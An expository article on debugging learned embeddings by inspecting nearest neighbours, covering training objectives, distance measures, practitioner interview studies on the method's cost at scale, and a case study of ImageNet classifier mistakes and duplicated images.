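# Inspecting nearest neighbours to debug learned embeddings, and why it is costly at industrial scale

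## What inspecting nearest neighbours involves

In machine learning, an embedding is the list of numbers a trained model uses to represent an item, such as a word, a photograph or a product in a shop's catalogue. Every item in a collection gets a list of the same length, from a few dozen numbers to several thousand. The numbers are coordinates, so each item is a point in a space with that many dimensions or, equivalently, an arrow from the origin to that point (a vector). "Embedding" can also mean the whole space of these vectors. Items that the model treats as similar lie close together in this space, and search engines and recommendation systems rely on that closeness to find items similar to what a user asked for.

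Inspecting nearest neighbours means looking up some items, seeing which others lie closest to them, and treating any that look wrong as a possible sign of a fault in the model or its data. This is useful because people can judge whether the ten words closest to "France" belong there, even though they can't tell whether the word's fifty coordinates are any good by reading them.

### How training places the items

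Nobody assigns the positions by hand. They come out of training, and an early language model shows how. Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, gave each of the 30,000 most common words in Wikipedia a vector, 50 numbers long in the version they displayed. Their neural network took in a window of eleven consecutive words, swapped each word for its vector and computed a single score, *f*. The researchers collected real windows *s* from the English Wikipedia and made fakes by putting a random word *w* in the middle of each. For a real window and its fake, the training cost was

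$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - f(s) + f(s^{w})\bigr)$$

which is zero once the real window outscores the fake by at least 1. Until then, training shifts the network's weights, and the word vectors along with them, a little in whichever direction lowers the cost.

"Spain" and "Italy" fit into many of the same windows. A network can most easily give both words high scores in those windows if their vectors are similar. This is because a neural network of this kind computes a continuous function, so a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. Words with nearly identical vectors will therefore get nearly identical scores in the same window, but two words of similar meaning may still end up far apart, which may be a sign of a problem to debug.

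Many recent models learn closeness more directly, through contrastive training. *SCOUT* (2026), a system that finds pictures of a person from a written description, trains on batches of images with their captions. For each image the model has to pick out the right caption among all the captions in the batch, and for each caption the right image. Write *x*ᵢ for the vector that the model computes from image *i*, *y*ⱼ for the vector of caption *j*, and sim for their cosine similarity (a measure of closeness, defined below). The usual loss for image *i* in a batch of *B* pairs is then

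$$-\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x_i,\,y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x_i,\,y_j)/\tau}}$$

where the constant τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. The loss falls when an image moves towards its own caption and when it moves away from the other *B* − 1.

*From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a study of texts in ancient languages, compares contrastive training with a method in which a decoder has to reproduce a sentence word by word from its embedding. The contrastive loss acts "directly on the geometry that similarity search uses", while the decoder's loss doesn't directly constrain the cosine similarities between embeddings. A strange neighbour list is therefore arguably stronger evidence of a problem in a contrastively trained embedding than in one learned as a by-product of another task.

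Under either kind of training, "alike" means alike for the purposes of the training task. The embedding models in *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian language models, learned to match texts from the same source, telling each match apart from 47 alternatives in the same batch. Most of the alternatives were about other subjects, so a model could find the right text by overlapping vocabulary, names and phrasing as well as by meaning. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, meaning that it works well enough for the training task but is unreliable outside it. Contrastive training can also separate things that belong together. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a large batch, or one from a narrow field, probably contains some texts that match the query but were not paired with it. The loss pushes these texts away from the query along with those that don't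 match.

### Measuring closeness

Two measures are in common use. The Euclidean distance between vectors *a* and *b* is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to any number of dimensions:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Here *a·b* is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the bars stand for a vector's length. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The *k* nearest neighbours of an item are the *k* other items with the smallest distance to it or the highest cosine similarity.

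In a two-dimensional example, the query (0.6, 0.8) has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The three candidates below also have length 1, so the cosine similarity between the query and each candidate is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For the candidate (0.8, 0.6), that sum is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

| Candidate | Cosine similarity to (0.6, 0.8) | Euclidean distance from (0.6, 0.8) |
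|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.89 |

With *k* = 2, both measures give the neighbours (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), in that order. The rankings match because the squared distance between vectors of length 1 equals 2 − 2 cos(*a*, *b*), so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by cosine. This is why de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, scaled their text vectors to unit length before looking for neighbours. Without scaling, the two rankings can differ greatly. If the candidate (3, 4) is added to the table, it ranks first by cosine similarity, with a value of 1, because it points in the same direction as the query. But it ranks last by distance, at 4 units from the query. Both measures have faults, and the choice between them is often a matter of habit. Collobert and Weston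 called their use of Euclidean distance arbitrary.

To retrieve the neighbours, a program computes the chosen measure between the query and every other item, then sorts the results. For very large collections, approximate search skips most of the comparisons. A person then reads the neighbour list, which shows the *k* nearest items in order of distance.

### Early neighbour lists

Neighbour lists appeared early in the history of neural word embeddings, when Collobert and Weston printed a table of five words with ten neighbours each. The neighbours of "france" included Spain, Italy, Russia and Poland, and those of "scratched", almost the rarest word in their dictionary, included "smashed", "ripped" and "brushed". They judged the embedding "extremely good, even for uncommon words". In a harder test, they trained the word vectors jointly on the window task and on semantic role labelling, which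 marks who did what to whom in a sentence, and the error rate on role labelling fell from 17.33 to 14.30 per cent. Four years later, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* introduced AlexNet, the network whose success turned computer vision towards deep learning, and included similar lists for pictures. One figure shows five test images, each followed by the training images whose vectors in the network's last hidden layer are closest to its own in Euclidean distance. The network had been trained to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes, and its vectors were a by-product. In both papers, the lists showcased what the network had learned.

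### Four steps, in one case

Finding faults by inspecting neighbours takes four steps: picking a point of interest, retrieving its neighbours, judging the list, and following up with a test. Most descriptions mention the middle steps. *Emblaze* (Sivaraman, Wu and Perer, 2022), a paper about a tool for comparing embeddings, describes practitioners identifying points of interest and examining their nearest neighbours in the full space. The follow-up test determines whether the person has learned anything from the inspection. One early paper includes all four steps.

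*Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) lists ten neighbours for each of six words, using a network trained only on semantic role labelling with a dictionary of 100,000 words. The paper describes the six words as randomly chosen, although five of them were already in the 2008 table. The middle column below gives the first four neighbours of three of the six words. The number after each word is its place in the dictionary, and higher numbers mean rarer words.

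| Point of interest | Neighbours after training on role labels | Neighbours after training on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| France (454) | persuade, Faw, Blackstock, Giorgi | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Italy |
| Xbox (6,909) | decadent, Divo, Verus, oxide | Amiga, PlayStation, MSX, iPod |
| megabits (87,025) | PPA, Uddin, biologically, kayak | octets, MB/s, bit/s, baud |

Judging the middle column took no expertise. The researchers wrote that neighbouring words did not seem to have related meanings, which they attributed to having too little training data for many words. The table of word vectors held 50 × 100,000 adjustable numbers, but the most common 15 per cent of words made up about 90 per cent of their newspaper text. Many words appeared only a few times, too seldom for training to fit 50 numbers to each.

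So they trained a language model on more text, 631 million words of Wikipedia, for about four weeks. As in 2008, the model learned to score real windows of text above corrupted ones. The neighbours changed to those in the right-hand column. When they used the new vectors as the starting point for the original tasks, the F1 score (which combines precision and completeness and has a maximum of 100) rose from 70.99 to 73.84 for role labelling, and from 81.47 to 87.58 for recognising names of people, places and organisations. Adding 221 million words from Reuters, with a larger dictionary and three more weeks of training, raised the two scores to 74.15 and 88.67.

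This is good evidence that the embedding had been limiting the network's performance, but weaker evidence for the explanation. By the table's numbering, "France" was among the most common 0.5% of words in the dictionary, yet its list of neighbours was as senseless as that of "megabits". The remedy also changed both the amount of text and the training task. Training on role labels may do little to place "France" near "Belgium", however often both words occur. Training the language model on only the small newspaper corpus would help to separate the two effects.

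Neighbours are sometimes harder to judge because the right ones depend on what the embedding is for. In the Wikipedia-trained embedding, the neighbours of "Jesus" include Kali, Indra and Vishnu, while in the 2008 table they include resurrection, prayer and Moses. Both lists make sense, since the first groups divine figures from any religion and the second groups things from the same religion. Similarly, carats and amperes appear further down the list for "megabits", which is fine if all units of measurement should be neighbours but not in a search engine for computer parts.

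### Ways of picking a point of interest

A large collection has far more items than a person can look up, so the number of useful findings per neighbour list read depends largely on which items are chosen. The most efficient place to start is a known mistake. If a classifier has wrongly labelled a photograph as a bus, the photograph's neighbours among the training images may show what it resembled. This requires someone to already have the right answers, and it only leads to faults that have shown up as errors.

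Others start with a hypothesis about which items the model represents badly or differently. The hypothesis may come from general expectations about what is hard for a model, such as rare words, words with several meanings, or photographs taken in poor light. It may also come from knowledge of the field. A biologist who knows which types of brain cell are related can look up one cell and see at once whether its neighbours are of the right types, while a programmer without that knowledge would see only a column of codes.

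Random draws need no hypothesis, and they are the only one of these methods that gives a fair idea of how common bad lists are. However, a precise estimate takes many draws. Even if thirty random lists include no bad ones, nearly one item in ten could still have a bad list, at 95 per cent confidence. The results also depend on what is sampled. In the newspaper text used in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, a uniform draw from the dictionary would pick a less common word 85 times out of 100, although these words make up only about a tenth of the running text. A draw from the running text would nearly always pick a common word. The right choice depends on whether the concern is the dictionary as a whole or what users encounter.

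Finally, a program can score every item and show a person those with the most extreme scores. The score might be the model's loss on the item, or the item's distance from its closest neighbour, which is large for isolated points. Sivaraman and colleagues compare two embeddings of the same items by computing the share of each item's *k* nearest neighbours (100 by default) that differ between the two. Such a score covers the whole collection, but it finds only the kind of oddity it measures, and a person still has to read the lists.

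### What a strange list may mean

A photograph labelled "wolf" might have ten nearest neighbours that are all labelled "husky". The label may be wrong, and the animal a husky. The photograph may show a wolf in snow, in a collection where most of the huskies are also in snow, so that the model has taken a shortcut and matched the background. The collection may have so few wolves that the model barely learned them and placed the photograph near the most similar images it had learned. Or the ten huskies may be copies of one photograph, in which case the list contains only one piece of evidence. With words, the shortcut might be spelling, which would place a term near others that share only its first letters.

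The list looks the same in all these cases because it records only which vectors are close, not why. Telling the causes apart takes information from outside the list. Someone who knows animals can look at the photograph and check whether the label is right. To test for a background shortcut, an engineer can paste the wolf onto grass, recompute its vector and see whether the huskies disappear from the list. Comparing the files reveals duplicates. To test the rare-item explanation, the engineer can count the wolves in the training set, then add more and retrain, much as the researchers did with words in 2011. Several causes can occur together, so finding one does not rule out the others. A strange list can also appear when the model and data are sound. The distance measure may have produced it, or the reader may have had in mind a different kind of similarity from the one the model was trained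 for.

### Why not read the neighbours off a plot

Many people first see an embedding as a two-dimensional plot. A projection maps each vector to a point, which makes clusters and outliers easy to see. PCA, the oldest of the common projection methods, plots the data along the two directions in which they vary most. The newer t-SNE and UMAP repeatedly adjust the points' positions so that, as far as possible, neighbours in the full space remain neighbours on the plot.

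A flat picture can never fully preserve the distances between embeddings in a high-dimensional space. In three dimensions, four points can all be the same distance apart, like the corners of a tetrahedron. On a sheet of paper only three can, so any flat picture of the tetrahedron has to place some corners closer together than others. In 768 dimensions, 769 points can all be the same distance apart, and the distances between real embeddings tend to be fairly similar.

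de Bodt and colleagues measured the damage. They took 485,859 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each with a vector of 768 numbers from a language model, and found every paragraph's ten nearest neighbours in the full space and again on the plot. The t-SNE plot kept 26 per cent of the true neighbours on average and the UMAP plot 8 per cent. For PCA the share rounded to zero. Somebody who clicked on a paragraph in the UMAP plot and read the ten closest points would, on average, be reading nine or more that were not on the true list. Yet both the t-SNE and the UMAP plots showed sensible clusters, with video games in one place and mathematics in another, and 8 per cent is thousands of times what random placement would give. The plots had kept the topics and lost most of the individual neighbours. On a smaller collection of 23,822 cells from the mouse brain, t-SNE did better and kept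 46 per cent.

The distortion can also create a boundary that isn't in the data. De Bodt and colleagues warn that in plots of human genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster, although the child's data lie between the two clusters. A reader would take the child for an ordinary member of that group.

Projections can still help with debugging. De Bodt and colleagues cite work in which projections exposed wrong labels and duplicated samples, and they recommend using projections to form hypotheses, which the analyst should then test by other means. Heiter, Martens and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pattern or Artifact?* that quality also varies within a single plot, so one tight cluster may be real and another an artifact of the method. Their tool, TRACE, colours each point by how well the plot preserves its neighbourhood. An analyst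 can also select a group of points and see their neighbours in the full space highlighted, wherever they appear on the plot.

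## What people who use embeddings say about the method

People who work with embeddings disagree about whether reading neighbour lists is worth the time. Before building Emblaze, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine of them by video call, for 53 minutes on average. Four were researchers in industry, four were graduate students and one was a professor. Looking up points of interest and reading their neighbours was among the most common methods they described, especially for language. The table lists each person's job and the view the paper attributes to them.

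| Participant | Job | Field | View of neighbour lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Graduate student | Computational social science | Used them extensively |
| P2 | Graduate student | Language | Used them extensively |
| P3 | Industry researcher | Language, computer vision | Used them |
| P4 | Industry researcher | Language | Too slow, except for demonstrations |
| P5 | Graduate student | Computational biology | Essential |
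| P6 | Industry researcher | Signal processing | Essential |
| P7 | Graduate student | Computational biology | None reported |
| P8 | Industry researcher | Language, signal processing | Used them |
| P9 | Professor | Computer vision, multimodal learning | Too slow, except for demonstrations |

Sivaraman and colleagues list only five people who used the method. They omit P5, probably by oversight, because a few lines later they report that P5 and P6 called neighbour lists "the most important tool we have", the highest praise in the interviews. Both were building models for other people or programs to use, and they valued the lists for exploration and debugging. P4 and P9 thought neighbour lists took too much time, though they would still produce a few to give an audience a concrete example of their results.

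### Employer, size or purpose

Sivaraman and colleagues link the complaint about time to heavier models and larger datasets, "especially in industry". Their table of participants gives little support to the link with industry. One of the two people who complained was a professor. Three of the four industry researchers used neighbour lists, as did three of the five academics. One of the three in industry, P6, was among the method's two strongest advocates. The professor may have worked with datasets of industrial size, but the paper doesn't give the size of anyone's dataset.

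Dataset size may explain the differences between participants better than employer does, but it doesn't explain them fully. Neither P4 nor P8 had a clear way to judge an embedding of a very large dataset, so both fell back on performance metrics. P4 found neighbour lists too slow, while P8 used them anyway and described the available tools as "very crude" sources of small clues.

Also, size alone may not make the method slow. A list of ten neighbours takes as long to read in a collection of ten million items as in one of ten thousand, so an engineer who knows which twenty words to check needs the same time for both. Size matters when the engineer doesn't know where to look and the fault affects a fixed number of items. If 100 items have bad lists, finding one by random draws takes about 100 tries in the smaller collection and about 100,000 in the larger. If the fault instead affects one item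 in 100, random draws find it equally fast in both.

A heavier model could also discourage inspection, because fixing the faults that neighbour lists reveal would take more resources. The researchers who found senseless neighbours for "France" in 2011 spent about four weeks training a language model to get better ones. Someone without the resources to retrain has less reason to look for faults.

The split fits somewhat better with what people wanted from the embedding. P1, P2, P6 and P7 considered embedding analysis important or even essential to their work. They formed hypotheses about how an embedding was organised and then tested them, and three of the four used neighbour lists. P6 also checked embeddings against prior knowledge of the data. P4 put task performance first, and often found understanding the embedding useful only when a model did badly. Someone with a hypothesis knows which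 items to look up and what a wrong list would look like, so a few lists may be enough, whereas someone who starts from a disappointing accuracy figure may know neither. The experts who tried *VibE* (2025), a tool for analysing the errors of vision models, likewise valued it for testing hypotheses, which their existing tools made hard. However, this explanation leaves out P3, P5, P8 and P9, because Sivaraman and colleagues don't describe how those four chose the items they looked up.

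The best-known conclusion from these interviews is that the method is too slow for people without known points of interest, though this is partly the researchers' own inference. Sivaraman and colleagues write that neighbours are a very useful indicator of quality, but that without points of interest chosen in advance it may be too difficult to find items worth including in a larger analysis. They present this as a restatement of the preceding complaints, which came from different participants. P4 and P9 complained about time. P7, a graduate student who developed projection methods, complained about having no known points of interest, and described running a projection on a new dataset and getting a "cloud of all blue points", with no labels to colour them by. Joining the two complaints is reasonable, since most of the time may well go on unremarkable lists of neighbours, but the paper doesn't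 report that P4 or P9 blamed their difficulty on a lack of starting points.

P9's other habits do support the researchers' reading. To compare a new image model with a baseline, P9 computed how the distance between each pair of images had changed, then examined the pairs whose distance had shrunk by the largest proportion. P9 also looked at whole clusters and found that one model grouped images by surface features, although the team wanted them grouped by meaning. So P9, a professor who thought neighbour lists were too slow, was still willing to examine individual items if a calculation had picked them out first.

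### Choosing what to look up

Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019), in *Embedding Comparator*, interviewed 13 people who used embeddings, ten in academia and three in industry, before designing a tool for comparing two embeddings of the same items. Eleven of the 13, including all three from industry, compared embeddings by selecting items and reading their neighbours. One of the other two, a language researcher, often printed a few neighbour lists in papers to show that a model had captured meaningful properties. P4 and P9 also thought lists were worth the time for this use, but for no other.

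Many of the 13 people began with a projection and then moved to individual items, which one of them called "global check and local check". A scholar studying how literary texts personify non-human characters saw on a plot that the embedding had separated into clusters, such as professions and types of education. The scholar then looked up known types of character within the clusters and found that the neighbours of "pilot" included "train conductor", a personifying term that was new to the study.

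People who used embeddings to study their data, such as historians of language and biologists, mostly used their knowledge of the field to choose which items to look up. They chose words they knew had changed meaning, or proteins they knew interacted with a particular virus. Those more interested in the model looked up items they expected to be hard for it, or items they thought would show an instructive difference between two models. One person in this second group also drew items at random.

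Few were happy with these methods. Six of the 13 interviewees, only one of them from industry, told Boggust and colleagues that they chose items ad hoc. Four said that looking up single items gave no insight into the embedding as a whole. The researchers describe finding items to compare as time-consuming, but their summary of the interviews does not list slow reading among the recurring problems.

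Some also feared that other researchers would accuse them of cherry-picking. This accusation is hard to rebut because a published table of neighbours doesn't show how many lists the researchers read before choosing which to print. If half the lists in an embedding are nonsense, someone who reads twenty will find about ten good ones, and can fill a table with five of them without altering any neighbours. Drawing the items at random would remove the problem, provided the researcher fixed the number of draws beforehand and printed every list. But random draws are a poor way to find rare faults, so such a sample may be of little use for debugging.

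The scholars who relied on expertise worried instead that they would miss anything they didn't expect. The "pilot" example suggests that this is only partly true. A neighbour list can surprise people about an item they decided to look up, but it can't draw their attention to one they never thought of. An expert in the history of English who looks up 50 words known to have changed meaning may learn something new about each and still overlook a 51st whose change nobody noticed. Similarly, an engineer who suspects that rare words are the problem will look up rare words, and may never find out that the model has also misplaced the names of months.

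### Lists and scores

People who evaluate embeddings with a performance score can't pick flattering items and don't have to guess where the faults are. Many of the people Boggust and colleagues interviewed therefore also compared their embeddings on a task, such as sorting books by genre. They found this more rigorous but less informative. A professor in the digital humanities thought the procedure "embarrassingly empirical", and a machine-learning researcher called qualitative analysis "often more powerful than just a single quantitative number". The professor was one of the two interviewees who didn't compare neighbour lists, so people who preferred lists weren't the only ones dissatisfied with scores.

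In *Latent Verse*, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that measures five properties of an embedding, including how well the items form groups and how well the vectors survive added noise. One measure, the silhouette score, compares each item's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, and has a maximum of 1. In a small trial, the score was 0.89 on artificial data with clear groups and 0.01 on data with no such structure. An engineer who gets 0.01 for a real embedding learns that the groups overlap, but not which items are in the wrong place.

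Three researchers tried the tool, two from genomics and proteomics and one from clinical machine learning. In a survey, Alafrange and colleagues asked them which evaluations they typically performed on embeddings. The eleven possible answers included "nearest-neighbor inspection", plots, clustering and performance on a task. Another question was about what made evaluation hard, and its options included the time needed to set up each check and the difficulty of connecting results to specific samples. Alafrange and colleagues don't report the answers to either question, so the study doesn't show whether any of the three inspected nearest neighbours.

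Alafrange and colleagues print each participant's ratings of nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. All three participants gave a 3 to "I could trace findings back to samples", the only statement that nobody rated above the midpoint. Neutral ratings alone are weak evidence of a problem, and one participant, who reported evaluating embeddings "rarely or never", also gave a 3 to every other statement except the one on ease of use. The written feedback is stronger evidence. Participants couldn't get from a reported result to the individual samples behind it, and one remarked that the reports "take some trust that the tool correctly generated the answers". Alafrange and colleagues have since added a way to export results for each sample.

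This difficulty hardly arises with a neighbour list, because the samples are the result. A reader who doubts that "Belgium" belongs near "France" can see both words on the screen. The reader has to trust that the program searched correctly, but can check a suspicious list by computing ten distances. However, even a hundred lists aren't enough to judge the embedding as a whole unless the items are a representative sample.

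### What samples this small can establish

Interviews with a few people are good at discovering which opinions and problems exist. If a share *p* of all users have some complaint, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen users has it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one user in five shares a complaint, the chance that at least one participant shares it is 87 per cent with nine people and about 95 per cent with 13, but only 49 per cent with three. The two larger sets of interviews therefore probably turned up most of the common complaints, assuming that the participants were reasonably typical and mentioned what bothered them. The LatentVerse trial, with three participants, could easily have missed several.

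A single case can also refute a sweeping claim. P6, who works in industry, considers neighbour lists essential, while P9, who works outside it, finds them too slow.

The interviews don't give reliable estimates of proportions. Two of nine participants in the Emblaze interviews found the method too slow, but even if the nine had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 3 and 60 per cent. They were not a random sample, and neither were the 13 people whom Boggust and colleagues recruited within their own organisation and through an open call on Twitter. Across both sets of interviews, six of the seven people in industry used neighbour lists, as did 11 of the 15 in academia. These figures don't suggest that industry has abandoned the method, but they can't show that industry uses it more than academia either, because the order would be reversed if two of the seven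 had answered differently.

Such small groups also can't separate causes that tend to occur together. People in industry often have larger datasets, heavier models and stricter performance targets. Telling which of these makes neighbour lists seem slow would require many more participants and a record of the size of each dataset. Both teams were also planning to build tools, which gave them a reason to listen for needs that existing tools didn't meet. The evidence is also limited to what people said about their work. Neither team reports how many minutes a list took to read or how many lists people read before finding a fault, so it is unclear how much time "too time-consuming" means.

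### Larger surveys

No large survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have included questions about neighbour lists. de Bodt and colleagues found few user studies even of projections, which are far more familiar, and called for more such studies. The larger surveys that exist cover related kinds of work.

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries about how they watch for faults in systems already in use. Most preferred automated monitoring because it was more efficient, but many relied on manual checks because the automated tools were complicated or didn't suit their application. If the same is true for embeddings, some people may be reading neighbour lists only because they have nothing better, and the number of users would overstate how much they like the method.

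Two studies looked at people who test language models by hand, a practice often called "vibe checks". *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) surveyed volunteers from X and Reddit about how they test models and where benchmarks fall short. Recruiting this way probably favours enthusiasts. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) looked at how practitioners evaluate products built on language models. None of the practitioners reported running comprehensive public benchmark suites to evaluate a product in use, and some used a few informal trials to decide what to measure formally. Neighbour lists could serve the same purpose in debugging an embedding. A few strange lists could suggest a fault, and a program could then count how many items it affects.

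*Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024) reports interviews with ten people at Google who worked with the text used to train and test language models. Some dealt with enormous datasets, yet all ten checked data by looking through a handful of examples in a spreadsheet. One described reading "the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle". A few used other methods, such as an interface for visualising embeddings, but none of these was common in the group. People with very large datasets therefore don't necessarily stop reading examples by hand. However, the participants were reading texts rather than neighbour lists, so we can't tell from the study how they would have judged nearest-neighbour inspection.

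Their complaints resemble those about embeddings. They admitted that their spot checks were open to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits one's expectations. One who built tools for selecting data said that having an expert check every example was "not scalable" to thousands of examples. Another, who refined models, assumed that the data team had already fixed any problems, and looked at the training data only when a trained model behaved oddly. P4 similarly thought that an embedding is worth understanding mainly when a model underperforms.

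Software has improved since the Emblaze interviews, when participants mostly probed embeddings with their own code snippets. Ren, Hohman and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Atlas*, present a free viewer from Apple that finds the nearest neighbours of any item in real time, without the user writing code, and can draw four million points at 60 frames a second. A person still has to choose the item and judge its neighbours. Ren and colleagues measured the drawing speed and compared the viewer's features with those of five other tools, but deferred a study of how analysts use it.

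## Explaining an image classifier's remaining mistakes

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every mistake that one of the best image classifiers of the time made on 20,000 photographs, then looked up each mistake's nearest neighbours among the training images. The findings describe the models of 2022, but they are still instructive because the researchers tested one of the explanations drawn from the neighbours and left others untested.

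### Which mistakes were real

The classifier, ViT-3B, has nearly three billion adjustable numbers. The researchers trained it on JFT-3B, a huge collection of images, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet, meaning that they continued its training on this smaller collection, which has 1,000 classes. ImageNet's creators set aside 50,000 validation images for testing and gave each one a single label. Many of these images show several things, so an earlier team had reviewed 20,000 of them and recorded which of the answers given by about 70 models were acceptable. ViT-3B made 676 mistakes according to those records.

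For 221 of the 676 supposed mistakes, no earlier model had given the same answer, so nobody had yet judged it. Five reviewers, the paper's authors, each judged all 221 and then discussed every image on which they disagreed. In one case the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same model of car with the same design of number plate, which showed that the answer was right. The panel threw out 140 of the 221 supposed mistakes in this way, then re-examined all the others, including answers that the earlier team had rejected. They confirmed 378 of the 676 as mistakes. The other 298, or 44 per cent, were correct or unclear answers, or images with a faulty label.

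Without this review, nearly half of the neighbour lists would have been used to explain mistakes the model may not have made. The panel also sorted the 378 remaining mistakes by type.

| Kind of mistake | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of two similar classes | 242 | A wall clock classified as a sundial |
| Object outside the 1,000 classes, given the nearest class | 54 | A chinchilla classified as a hamster |
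| Spurious correlation (an answer apparently based on surrounding cues) | 52 | A desk with a monitor and mouse classified as a desktop computer, with no computer in view |
| Unusual example of its class | 30 | A stove classified as a hamper |

The reviewers considered about 40 per cent of the mistakes "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong.

### Ten neighbours for each mistake

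For each of the 378 mistakes, Vasudevan and colleagues retrieved the ten nearest training images using an exact rather than an approximate search. Looking at all 3,780 images for ten seconds each would take one person about ten and a half hours, on top of the panel's work. The researchers don't report how many lists they read or how long it took, and they mention examining the neighbours of only "several" of the major spurious correlations.

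The lists led Vasudevan and colleagues to a fault in the dataset. The training set contained pixel-for-pixel copies of 797 validation images, and every copy had a different label from the validation image. There were far fewer lists than that, so the total must have come from a search of the whole validation set. They concluded that ImageNet's creators had removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, later found the same 797 images and also found that their labels conflicted.

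The neighbours also included near-duplicates, such as cropped copies and other shots from the same scene. One validation image, labelled "Australian terrier", shows two dogs playing. All ten of its neighbours show the same two dogs, and each has one of two labels. For a photograph of a loudspeaker, eight of the ten neighbours show the same equipment, with labels including "CD player" and "cassette player". Vasudevan and colleagues often came across such cases but could not estimate how common they were. Two years later, Kisel and colleagues searched systematically, checked the candidates by hand, and found 269 validation images with near-duplicates in the training set.

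### Retraining without the duplicates

The duplicates could explain some mistakes, because a network trained on one label for a photograph will probably give that label again in the test, where the correct label is different. To check this, Vasudevan and colleagues removed the 831 training copies (some images had more than one) and trained two networks again. They fine-tuned ViT-3B afresh and trained ResNet-50, a much smaller network, from scratch. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Top-1 accuracy counts only the original label as correct, while multi-label accuracy counts any answer that the reviewers considered valid.

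| Network | Training copies | Top-1, all images | Top-1, duplicated images | Multi-label, all images | Multi-label, duplicated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Kept | 76.0 | 26.9 | 84.8 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Removed | 76.0 | 40.2 | 84.6 | 82.1 |
| ViT-3B | Kept | 89.5 | 42.5 | 97.8 | 93.4 |
| ViT-3B | Removed | 89.4 | 45.1 | 97.4 | 94.0 |

Overall accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, which the researchers found unintuitive. The duplicated images are only 1.6 per cent of the validation set, so ResNet-50's gain of 13.3 points on them could add only about 0.2 points to its overall score, and ViT-3B's gain of 2.6 points only 0.04. The small falls may be due to chance. The researchers removed fewer than one training image in a thousand, and they give no margin of error for differences between training runs.

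The columns for duplicated images are a better test, and all four comparisons in them went in the expected direction. ResNet-50's gain in top-1 accuracy amounts to about 106 of the 797 images, which is good evidence that the conflicting copies had been causing some of its apparent mistakes.

Although the duplicates were a real fault in the data and the most striking discovery from the neighbour lists, they explain very few of the 378 mistakes that remained after the review. Only 320 of the duplicated images were among the 20,000 with multiple labels, and ViT-3B's gain of 0.6 points on those is about two images. One reason is that most of the conflicting labels weren't wrong. Of the 331 training copies of those 320 images, 219 had a label that the reviewers accepted as another valid description of the photograph.

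### A hammer among shovels

Mistakes that involve spurious correlations are harder to explain than confusions between two breeds of dog, so Vasudevan and colleagues looked to the nearest neighbours for clues. In one photograph, the model mistook a hammer for a shovel. All ten neighbours showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other validation image of a hammer showed one upright or outdoors. In another example, involving the class "dishwasher", eight of the ten neighbours showed cluttered dishes but no dishwasher. The researchers found that such patterns were relatively common.

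These lists suggest the model had learned to associate "shovel" with an upright tool outdoors, and "dishwasher" with a pile of dishes. Nobody tested either explanation. The model may have responded to the hammer's outdoor background, its upright position or the shape of its long handle, and all ten neighbours share all three.

The comparison with other hammers is weaker than it seems because it covers only the class's 50 validation images. The model learned from the training set, which typically has about 1,300 images per class. If upright hammers outdoors are common there, a lack of examples can't explain the mistake. The two sets can differ greatly. Kisel and colleagues found that the validation images for "canoe" all show kayaks, while the training images are mostly canoes.

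Even the label "spurious correlation" is open to dispute. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) objected that panel reviews are slow and inconsistent, and wrote a program to sort mistakes into the same categories. Of the 52 mistakes that the panel attributed to spurious correlation, the program put seven in that category. It does so only if the wrong answer and a right one often appear together in other photographs, so it would miss a shortcut based on posture or background. But the panel's categories weren't always better. When Peychev and colleagues checked by hand the 85 mistakes that the panel and the program had explained differently, they clearly preferred the panel's category for only 32.

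### Neighbours from before fine-tuning

Vasudevan and colleagues studied the finished classifier's mistakes, but they found the neighbours using vectors from an earlier version of the network, trained on JFT-3B and not yet fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights and therefore its vectors, so the ten images closest to the hammer in the finished model may not all have been shovels.

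Unless JFT-3B contained the same pictures, ImageNet's training images had no influence on these vectors, so the hammer image was already close to the shovel images before the network had trained on any of them. At most, fine-tuning on the shovel images taught the network to label images in that part of the space as "shovel".

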